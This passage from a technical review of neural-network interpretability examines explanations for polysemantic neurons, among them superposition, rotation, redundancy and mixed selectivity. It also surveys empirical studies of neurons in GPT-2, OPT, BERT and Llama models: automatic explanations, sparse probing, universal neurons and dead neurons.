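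It is less clear what would play the role of the L1 penalty in a language model. Developers seldom use that penalty, as the report acknowledges, and the report leaves open whether activation functions or normalisation have a similar effect. Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. The hidden neurons in their model also have no activation function, so one neuron can be positive for dogs and negative for airplanes. Gated neurons can also take both signs, unlike ReLU neurons, so in this respect the mechanism fits current language models better than older ones.

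### Rotated features

Even if every feature has a dimension to itself, every neuron can look mixed. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two neurons. If feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives

A: (0.71, 0.71)

B: (−0.71, 0.71)

and the two activations become

h_1 = 0.71A − 0.71B

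h_2 = 0.71A + 0.71B

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the network can recover A as 0.71(h_1 + h_2) and B as 0.71(h_2 − h_1) without interference. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires feature directions to overlap. Under that definition, this is not superposition, even though both neurons are polysemantic.

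When both features are on at full strength, h_1 is exactly zero. Recording only that neuron would show no activation, even though the input contains both features it helps to represent.

The activation function is the main reason to expect features to align with individual neurons, but it favors alignment only weakly when features are sparse. Suppose the two rotated values pass through ReLUs. The activations are then (0.71, 0.71) for A alone and (0, 0.71) for B alone. A later layer can read A as 1.41h_1 and B as 1.41(h_2 − h_1), which is correct in both cases. When both features are on, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the same readout wrongly gives 0 for A and 2 for B. Sparse features are rarely on together, so aligning them with neurons would reduce the training loss very little.

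Sometimes an off-axis arrangement is simply the convenient one. A layer that has to multiply two quantities can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

with some neurons for the sum and others for the difference. All of these neurons respond to both x and y. Anyone who varied x and y one at a time would call them polysemantic, but it would be just as reasonable to call the sum and the difference the features. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on the observer's list of features.

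If rotation mixed features across a whole layer rather than just two neurons, each feature would activate nearly every neuron faintly and none strongly. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, a feature with a random direction has a typical weight of 1/√14,336, or about 0.008, on any one neuron. A neuron that is always weakly active would not be spare capacity in such a layer, because the layer represents everything through weak activity. Removing one neuron would take away less than a hundredth of a percent of the feature's squared length.

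In principle, researchers can tell rotation from superposition by looking for a rotation that makes every unit monosemantic. Such a rotation exists if the features are merely rotated, but not if there are more features than neurons. In a language model, though, researchers have no list of features to check the result against. Shi and colleagues stress that labeling neurons does not reveal how many features a layer has or how their directions are arranged. Researchers can show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions only by recovering that many features from it.

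### Redundancy as protection against noise

Using more neurons than strictly necessary can help a noisy network. Dropout, a common training method, sets a random share D of the neurons to zero at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. If a feature depends on a single neuron, dropout erases it with probability D. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat this as the problem of sending a message over an unreliable line, which engineers solve with error-correcting codes.

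The simplest protection against dropout is to copy each feature into a second neuron, which makes the layer redundant but leaves every neuron monosemantic. Mixing the features can protect two of them, A and B, with three neurons instead of four. The three neurons hold A, B and A + B. If dropout erases any one of these values, the other two still determine it. A, for instance, is the third value minus the second. The third neuron is polysemantic even though the layer has more neurons than features.

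The scheme works only if the network can detect which neuron dropout has erased. Marshall and Kirchner's proof ensures this by assuming that zero is never an actual value, so a zero always indicates an erasure. This is a strong assumption for sparse features, which are usually zero.

The benefit of redundancy grows with depth. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without noise. With no redundancy, the amount that survives N layers of dropout is about

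C(1 − D)^N

With a good error-correcting code, it is about

C(1 − D)

At a dropout rate of 20%, ten layers leave 11% of the information without redundancy and 80% with it.

Marshall and Kirchner also calculate the best code without noise. If each feature is zero on a share S of inputs, it needs only about 1 − S dimensions, or a tenth of a dimension when S is 90%. Sparsity therefore favours encoding many features in few neurons, while noise favours spreading each feature over more neurons. Both can leave a neuron responding to several features, so one cannot tell from polysemanticity alone which of the two caused it.

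To find out how networks respond to noise, Marshall and Kirchner trained an image autoencoder at several dropout rates and measured the eigenvalues of each layer's activation covariance matrix, which show how much the activations vary along different directions. In a highly redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variation, so the eigenvalues fall off steeply. Higher dropout generally made them fall off more steeply. In the middle and late layers, the decline also had something of a step, most clearly at the higher dropout rate. An error-correcting code would produce such a step, but the experiment did not identify the code.

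This is decent evidence that noise makes a network's code more redundant, but weaker evidence that noise makes neurons polysemantic, because copies of monosemantic neurons would also make the eigenvalues fall off faster. GPT-2 XL, the only language model in the paper, does not look very redundant by this measure, since its eigenvalues fell off slowly in every layer. Developers now pretrain many large language models without dropout, the most obvious source of this kind of noise, so the argument applies less directly to current models, though redundancy could still come from elsewhere.

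### Distributed codes and mixed selectivity

The idea that a pattern of neurons can represent a concept is much older than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to papers from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed representations spread over many units. Hinton showed that networks could learn such representations, with individual units standing for properties of the concepts. A unit for "made of metal" would respond to coins, cars and saucepans. It would look polysemantic to someone who sorted its inputs by object, but not to someone who sorted them by material.

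*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a network can use ambiguous neurons. One neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Neither alone is enough to identify a car, but a car neuron in the next layer can have a threshold that it passes only when both are active. That layer's neurons for ears, clocks, noses and dumbbells can stay below their own thresholds. This works whether or not the layer is short of neurons.

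GPT-2 XL shows some sign of patterns like this. Marshall and Kirchner used GPT-4 to describe the activity of random mixtures of neurons, then scored each description by how well another model could predict the activity from it. Compared with existing scores for single neurons, the mixtures did well in the layers where single neurons did poorly, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. That would make sense if features in those layers were spread over many neurons. But there is no reason to expect a random mixture to match a feature, so a good score may just mean that the mixture tracks something broad, such as the topic of the text.

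Neuroscientists have studied a related phenomenon called mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to a combination of task variables. Black and colleagues treat this as the neuroscientific name for polysemanticity, citing Fusi and colleagues (2016). Shi and colleagues distinguish the two, because mixed selectivity concerns variables that a task combines, while a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things.

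Mixed responses are useful because they let a linear readout compute more functions. Suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. It can only add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. If the layer before has one neuron for A and one for B, the later neuron can't do this. With neither signal present the total is zero, so the threshold can't be negative. Each signal alone must push the total above the threshold, so the two together push it higher still and the neuron fires when it shouldn't.

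Now add a mixed neuron M = ReLU(A + B − 0.5):

| A | B | M | 3(A + B) − 4M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three neurons, and it gives the right answer in every case. M responds three times as strongly to both signals together as to either alone, and the readout uses the fact that this is more than the sum of the two separate responses. A neuron that just added A and B would not help, because the readout can already add them. Rotating the features gives no advantage for the same reason.

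There are 16 ways to divide the four cases into yes and no. The readout can produce 14 of them without M and all 16 with M, because M moves the four patterns of activity out of a single plane. Nonlinear mixing helps by increasing the number of dimensions the activity occupies. Shi and colleagues recount that Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found evidence of this in the prefrontal cortex. After Rigotti's team enlarged the recorded population by resampling, its activity occupied the largest number of dimensions their estimate allowed. A simulated population of unmixed neurons with the same amount of noise occupied fewer dimensions.

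Mixing is a disadvantage if the readout needs the original signals. Shi and colleagues also describe a study by Orhan and Ma (2015), who modelled noisy neurons that average over two stimuli. In their numerical comparisons, mixing impaired recovery of the individual stimuli more than either halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling their variability did. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

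Mixed selectivity could well benefit feed-forward layers, since they compute functions of their inputs, but only when two features occur together and their combination matters. This could explain a neuron that responds to French text and to cooking, and most strongly to French recipes, but not one that responds to an obscure programming language and to medieval heraldry, because text rarely combines those topics. Mixed selectivity therefore does little to explain the odd pairings that first made polysemantic neurons seem puzzling, whereas superposition and chance alignment both favour pairings of features that rarely occur together.

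### What each explanation predicts

A list of the things that activate a neuron can't settle why it responds to all of them. Other observations could help. Most of the predictions here are deductions from small models, with superposition included for comparison:

| Explanation | Adding neurons to the layer | Training again from another seed | Removing one neuron | Behaviour on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
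| Superposition | Mixing falls, and is unnecessary at about one neuron per feature | The same important features get their own neurons, but the others can group differently | Weakens or removes several features | Rare features share neurons, so a quiet neuron can respond strongly to unrelated rare things |
| Chance alignment | Mixing falls slowly, and collisions persist until neurons approach the square of the number of features | Different features share a neuron | Removes every feature that depends on the neuron | Rarity matters only because rare features seldom meet and can go on sharing |
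| Rotation | Mixing need not fall | Individual neurons differ, but a rotation can bring the networks into line | Slightly weakens every feature in the rotated group | A rare feature causes weak activity in many neurons |
| Redundant coding | The network can add protection, so mixing need not fall | The amount of redundancy depends on the noise, but the code can differ | Does little harm, even when the feature is present | A protected rare feature also survives the loss of one neuron |
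| Mixed selectivity | Mixing remains as long as combinations are useful | Different mixtures support the same readouts | Harms tasks that need the combination | The neuron may respond most to an unusual combination |

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to testing the effect of adding neurons, in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On small logical tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where each neuron had been carrying the most features. For those networks, this favours superposition over the view that neurons mix features by harmless accident, because separating the features should not improve accuracy if sharing a neuron does no harm. The result is not conclusive, since the extra neurons might have helped in other ways.

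Comparing networks trained from independent starting weights could be especially informative about whether features share neurons by chance. In a network of 1,000 neurons, two given features share a neuron by chance with a probability of about one in 2,000. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation if the same strange pairing appeared in two such networks. Neurons have no fixed order, so the comparison must first match them across networks by what they respond to.

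Removal experiments can separate redundancy from superposition, but only on text that contains the feature being studied. On such text, a redundant code should still work after one neuron is removed and fail when several of the feature's neurons are removed together. Under superposition, removing even one of these neurons should measurably weaken the feature. If the feature is rare, average loss may barely change in either case.

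Nobody has yet used such tests to produce an estimate for language models. *Incidental polysemanticity* asked whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether one could tell which from the trained weights alone. Bereska and Gavves adopt superposition as their working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues accept that toy models establish the tradeoff behind it, but conclude that researchers have not measured how much superposition, rotation and noise-driven redundancy each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

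## What neurons in trained language models respond to

Most of the evidence about individual neurons in language models comes from recorded activations. Researchers run a large body of text through a model, store each neuron's activations and look for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. This requires no retraining and works on any model with open weights. However, a person or another model has to identify the pattern, and both can identify patterns that aren't there.

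### Reading the strongest examples

In 2020, Geva and colleagues described a feed-forward layer as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts and its output vector is the value stored under that key. Annotators read the 25 text fragments that most activated each neuron in a sample drawn from every layer of a 16-layer model. They found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared final word, while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning.

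Two patterns, such as "ends in 'goal'" and "about football", can describe the same fragments, so an average of 3.6 patterns is not a count of unrelated concepts and does not by itself establish polysemanticity.

Top examples can also mislead a reader about what a neuron does. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons near the end of the network that lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. These neurons activate far more often when the next token does belong to the set, so the top examples for a year-suppressing neuron would show one year after another, and a reader might well conclude that the neuron predicts them. Raising the activation of another neuron, in the final layer, made the model less confident overall, because the neuron's large output vector changed the scale of the final normalisation step.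 This neuron had almost no direct effect on which token the model favoured.

### Automatic explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Reading examples by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead, for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from its activations, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. Each explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

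OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. An explanation may score poorly because the neuron responds to many unrelated things, because it responds to one thing that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 missed an obvious pattern. GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and average scores rose with the capability of the explaining model. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how many neurons have a simple meaning, especially now that much stronger models exist.

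The high scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with explanation scores of 0.8 or above. For each neuron, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and other sentences on which the neuron activated. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fitted, and the explanations covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate in a sentence about Thursday but activated in one about Philadelphia.

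The original scoring could easily miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five from the top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on "2000" but whose explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching it is about 0.5%.

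Their own test counts any activation above zero, so a faint response weighs as much as a strong one. This weakness matters for quiet neurons. GPT-4's explanations mainly described strong activations, and some of the apparent errors may be weak activations that the explanations never covered. If so, the explanations describe strong activity better than they appear to, but they leave much of the weak activity unexplained.

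Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. In one example, a "years" neuron is set to the value it had for a different year while the model completes "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represented the year, the answer should change. They found little to no such effect. This counts against a single neuron representing the concept, but the result would be the same if the neuron represented it jointly with others.

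A further comparison suggests that many neurons do carry some of the information. The audit trained linear probes to predict from neurons' activations whether an explanation applied to a word. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two kinds of accuracy above:

| Neurons available to the probe | F1 with neurons chosen for matching explanations | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
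| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations hardly help in choosing which ones to use. A distributed code would produce this result, although a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

Later methods sample a wider range of activations. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, scored explanations on examples from each tenth of the activation distribution, so an explanation that fits only the strongest activations gets a lower score. Researchers have also largely switched from explaining neurons to explaining the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

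### Sparse probing

Probing works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with a feature, such as "this text is in French", and looks for neurons that predict it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and others restricted a linear probe to k neurons, so that it predicts the feature from

a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_k h_k + b

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) trained linear classifiers to detect features of the input text from the activations of only k neurons. It tested more than 100 features in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If one neuron does as well as many, the model seems to have a dedicated neuron for the feature, whereas if accuracy keeps rising with k, the feature is spread over several.

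In early layers, features such as two-word phrases depended on combinations of neurons that each responded to many other things, which the paper interpreted as superposition. In middle layers, single neurons appeared to represent broader properties of the context, such as the language of the text.

A neuron with a good probe score for French predicts French but may also respond to other features, so researchers can call it "dedicated" only relative to the features they tested. A bad score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can do poorly even when a code separates two features almost perfectly, as in the toy example of two features in one dimension.

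Later recordings support the broad contrast between layers. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that recur across separately trained models and found that those responding to single words or word pieces are mostly in the first two layers. They also found many that respond to topics or to non-English text. It is less certain that the early layers show superposition, because some of the mixing there may come from shared words rather than shared neurons.

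### Random directions can look meaningful

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a coherent set of top examples indicates something special about the neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on BERT, an early Google transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences.

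| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns also changed with the kind of text. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they described dated historical events, and in novels, they described characters pulling documents and cards out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

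Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different dataset gives a different group of neighbours. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted without them.

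The "neurons" in this experiment are entries of the final layer's output, which belong to the residual stream. Theory already predicts that these entries should be no more meaningful than random directions, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. The result is therefore limited evidence against feed-forward neurons, since the experiment did not test whether hidden units in the feed-forward layers would beat random directions. It does show that coherent top examples are not enough to establish that a unit has a meaning.

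The study also found some patterns that held across datasets. For each unit, the team divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of unit–word pairs. Random ordering would produce a steady trend in a single dataset 1.7% of the time, and in all four far less often. The top ten sentences were a poor place to look for these trends because a sentence touches on many concepts.

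The illusion is especially troublesome for rarely active neurons. If the sample doesn't contain a neuron's real trigger, the passages that activate it most may still look coherent. The researcher is then left with a convincing but wrong explanation, which is worse than having none. Repeating the analysis on different kinds of text is an easy precaution, but it helps only if one of them contains the trigger.

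### One word with two meanings

A neuron that activates on both "bank" the lender and "bank" the side of a river looks polysemantic. But it may just detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how much apparent polysemanticity comes from words of this kind. They compared neuron activity on pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
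|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as lender in both sentences | "bank" as lender, "bank" as riverside |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

The informative cells are same word with different meaning, which isolates the effect of the word form, and different word with same meaning, which isolates the effect of the concept. The sentences came from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and covered 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses. For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the feed-forward activations at the target word and calculated their cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two patterns of activity are. They summarised the result as

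R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

R is positive when sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. Its average was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word used with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Word form mattered most in early layers. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which fits the older finding that lower layers respond to shallow patterns.

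Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to the same data. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a high-scoring neuron shared a word form rather than representing two different concepts. The experiment deliberately used words with several senses, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary text. Correcting for word form removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of such neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across all layers. They consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

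Some of the overlap may arise because GPT-2 and the other left-to-right models process "bank" before they see the words after it. In "the bank of the river", nothing before "bank" indicates which sense is meant, so the activity has to be similar for either sense. BERT and ELECTRA see the words on both sides, and in those models the contribution of word form fell more steeply with depth. Also, a dictionary synonym is not always a good substitute in context, which would lower the overlap for shared meanings.

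The evidence from removing neurons is harder to interpret. When the activations of neurons selective for one sense of a word were replaced with their averages, perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and fell by 0.10 on sentences using the other sense. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons lowered perplexity on the first set of sentences by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 increase. The contrast between senses is suggestive, but these measurements look noisy.

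Neurons that detect a spelling resemble Hinton's "made of metal" unit, which looks polysemantic to someone who sorts its inputs by object. Such a neuron is monosemantic if spellings count as features, and its responses can be explained without superposition or an accident of training. However, shared spelling does little to explain neurons that respond to different words with unrelated meanings, which are the ones that make polysemanticity puzzling.

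### Different concepts at different strengths

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured how strongly neurons respond to a concept, rather than only whether they respond. They ran labelled texts, such as news stories about sport, business, science or world affairs, through several models and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each label. The activations for one label usually formed a rough bell curve, and in the neurons with the largest activations, the curves for different labels often had clearly different centres.

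For each concept, the researchers took the range of a unit's values within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that concept, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. To test whether the ranges matter, they compared setting a unit to zero only when its value fell inside the target concept's range with setting it to zero on every input. A useful intervention should make the model fail to recognise the target concept without affecting its recognition of other concepts.

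| Model and dataset | Method | Drop in accuracy on target concept | Drop on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | Whole unit | 81 points | 15 points |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | Range only | 78 points | 2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | Whole unit | 99 points | 91 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | Range only | 99 points | 66 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | Whole unit | 93 points | 66 points |
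| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | Range only | 94 points | 48 points |

Removing ranges also harmed general language ability less than removing whole units did. With news topics, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when the team removed ranges and to 12.8 when they removed whole units.

Some of this advantage is expected, because the two methods zero nearly the same values on texts about the target concept, and the range method zeroes fewer on other texts. The size of the advantage is more informative, and in Llama it is disappointing. Erasing one encyclopedia topic by range still lowered results on the others by 66 points, because the ranges overlap. On a dataset of emotions, 42% of the comparisons between two concepts in one Llama unit had an overlap above 75%, and only 4% had an overlap below 25%. The separation was cleanest in BERT, which had been fine-tuned on the categories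 in the test.

The paper's measure of polysemanticity is also loose. A unit counts as important for a concept if its average absolute activation is among the highest, and as polysemantic if it is important for more than one concept. A unit that is strongly active on all text would count as polysemantic even if it did not distinguish between the concepts.

If ranges carry information, researchers can't treat weak activations as noise. Suppose a unit averages 0.1 on sport, 0.4 on business and 0.7 on science. With a firing threshold of 0.5, it would appear to respond only to science, and it would appear dormant in a sample of sports stories. Setting it to zero would not be neutral either, because zero is much closer to its average for sport than to its average for science.

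It is uncertain whether this applies to feed-forward neurons, because the units here are once again entries of a layer's output. Smooth bell curves with shifted centres are what one would expect if each entry received small contributions from many features, as in a rotated or distributed code. For feed-forward neurons in a Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues found that most of the influence came from the highest and lowest few percent of activations, which leaves less room for meanings in the middle. A later neuron also can't isolate a middle range from one input alone, because its response to that input only rises or only falls under ReLU. The model would need to combine several neurons to do so. (The comparison of neurons with transcoders, covered later, looks at strong and weak activations separately.)

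### Do the same neurons appear in other models?

If neurons mix features by chance, models that start from different random weights should mix them differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each and, for every neuron in one model, found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. For a baseline, they repeated this after mixing the other model's neurons with a random matrix, which destroys any special role of the neuron axes. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

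In the medium-sized GPT-2, about 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) counted as universal, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to one word or word piece, others to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

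Compared with others in the same layer, these neurons tended to have large weights and strongly negative biases, so they were usually inactive but occasionally very active. The remaining neurons typically had inputs to the activation function that followed a bell curve. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, which discourages keeping large weights that do nothing. A low firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is redundant, and some of the quietest neurons recur across training runs.

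This is good evidence that chance alone does not determine what neurons respond to, at least for monosemantic neurons. The other 95 to 99% are harder to interpret, because chance alignment would leave most neurons unmatched, but so could rotation or superposition. The test also rejects neurons that match only in part. If a neuron in one model responds to rare features A and B, and its best match in another responds to A and C, all equally strongly, their correlation is only about 0.5. The pair then fails once the baseline is subtracted, even though the neurons share half their features. The low share of universal neurons therefore shows that whole neurons seldom recur across models, but the individual features they respond to may still recur.

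The experiment also revealed near-duplicates within a single model, including 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. These might be redundant, but very few had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates may respond to the same common features while each also responds to its own rarer ones. In that case, a neuron that seems redundant on ordinary text could still be the only one that responds to something unusual. Alternatively, several noisy copies together could give a better estimate than any one alone.

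A smaller study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), followed universal neurons through training. Their share in GPT-2 Small rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The evidence against chance is that these neurons recur across seeds. Stability alone would not be evidence, because neurons also settle early and stay put under the chance account.

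Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. If that is right, about 94% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons would be close to redundant, which is hard to reconcile with how sharply performance falls when researchers prune far fewer neurons. The result needs replication before anyone treats it as evidence of redundancy.

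### Interference between unrelated features

Finding the same mixtures in different models would be more informative than finding the same clean neurons. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such mixtures using sparse autoencoder features from two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They selected pairs of features whose descriptions were unrelated but whose directions overlapped, and treated the overlap as interference. One recurring pair linked locations with data types in programming languages.

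In the small models, pushing the activations along one feature's direction made tokens associated with an overlapping feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. This is partly geometric, because adding a vector that overlaps with a second direction also adds some of that direction. Gong and colleagues also tested whether the pairings carried over to larger models. They took short texts that strongly activated an interfering feature in the small models, put them in front of a prompt, and checked whether tokens of the target type entered the larger model's 30 most likely predictions.

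| Target type | Larger model | Text from strongly interfering features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 17.9% |
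| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2% | 42.2% |

Eight of the nine differences were statistically significant, but most were only two or three percentage points, and several other types of feature showed no clear transfer. A bigger problem is that the supposedly interfering text did worse than the random baseline in two of the small models' own tests, for numbers in GPT-2 Small and science in Pythia-70M. If the effect in large models comes from interference that the small models share, it should be easiest to see there.

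Gong and colleagues argue that the transfer challenges the view of polysemanticity as an accident of training. Pure chance would not produce the same pairings in separately trained models, but the paired features may be more related than their descriptions suggest. When a language model was asked which of two feature pairs was more closely related, it picked the strongly interfering pair 64% of the time, although the two pairs had equally dissimilar descriptions. Text about locations and text about data types may well have something in common, such as tables and forms, that a short description leaves out. Models trained on similar text could then learn overlapping directions because the features occur together.

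That explanation counts against chance, but it doesn't support the kind of superposition seen in the toy models, where features share space because they rarely occur together. The experiment also compares feature directions rather than neurons, and two directions can overlap without any single neuron responding strongly to both.

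## How often neurons fire in trained language models

Measuring how often a neuron fires is easier than working out what it responds to, because nobody has to interpret the inputs that activate it. The count is clearest in ReLU models, where an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Much of the evidence on dead neurons comes from OPT, a family of ReLU models that Meta released in 2022.

### Dead neurons in OPT

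Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which feed-forward neurons fired in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their sample of over 20 million tokens included Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems, computer code, legal texts, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament. They called a neuron dead if it never fired on this text.

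In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. Similarly, the layers with the most dead neurons were the ones where the remaining neurons fired least often.

A smaller count on different text had similar results. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, checked three layers of OPT-6.7B on question-answering sets, online comments and film reviews. About 23% of neurons were dead in the first layer, 0.2% in the middle layer and 0.1% in the last.

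Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have fewer concepts to represent per neuron. These layers mostly handle shallow patterns, such as particular words and short phrases, and there are few enough of these that a large model can give some of them a neuron each. Later layers handle meaning and reasoning, where possible concepts far outnumber neurons. On this reading, superposition occurs mainly in the later layers, and the early layers have more neurons than they need.

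The dead neurons in OPT's early layers contrast with the sparse-probing results, which suggested that early layers of the Pythia models pack many word-level features into shared neurons. Both findings could be right, each for different models or even for different neurons in one layer. But the dead neurons suggest that OPT's early layers are not short of neurons, unless training made poor use of them.

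The 350M model also fits the explanation poorly. It has no dead neurons, although every other OPT model follows the pattern. Voita and colleagues attribute the difference to its design, which normalises the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward block rather than before. The number of shallow patterns in English is the same for every model, so the ratio of concepts to neurons can't be the full explanation, and something about how the network trains must also matter.

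### Neurons that detect a single word

Many of the living neurons in OPT's early layers fire on only a handful of tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it passed three tests:

- between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations
- it fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears
- the tokens that pass the second test still account for at least 95% of its activations.

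They left out the marker at the start of each text, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors. The tokens for one detector are usually variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. A neuron like this is inactive on the vast majority of tokens, so most definitions based on firing rate would count it as dormant. Yet it responds reliably to specific tokens, which is some of the clearest evidence that a rarely active neuron can have a definite role.

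The output vectors of token detectors suggest that these neurons have a function. For over 80% of them, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron, whereas we would expect about half if the direction were random. The "weather" neuron, for example, lowers the score of "weather" and raises those of "patterns" and "conditions". This is evidence against the possibility that the neurons are nearly dead and that one word happens to push each of them over its threshold. Such a neuron would also tend to fire on variants of its word, because variants have similar vectors.

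The residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up predicting the next one, so removing the current token's identity is useful. Voita and colleagues inferred that some neurons do this from a comparison of their output vectors with the model's vocabulary. They did not test the model without these neurons, so we don't know how much its predictions depend on them.

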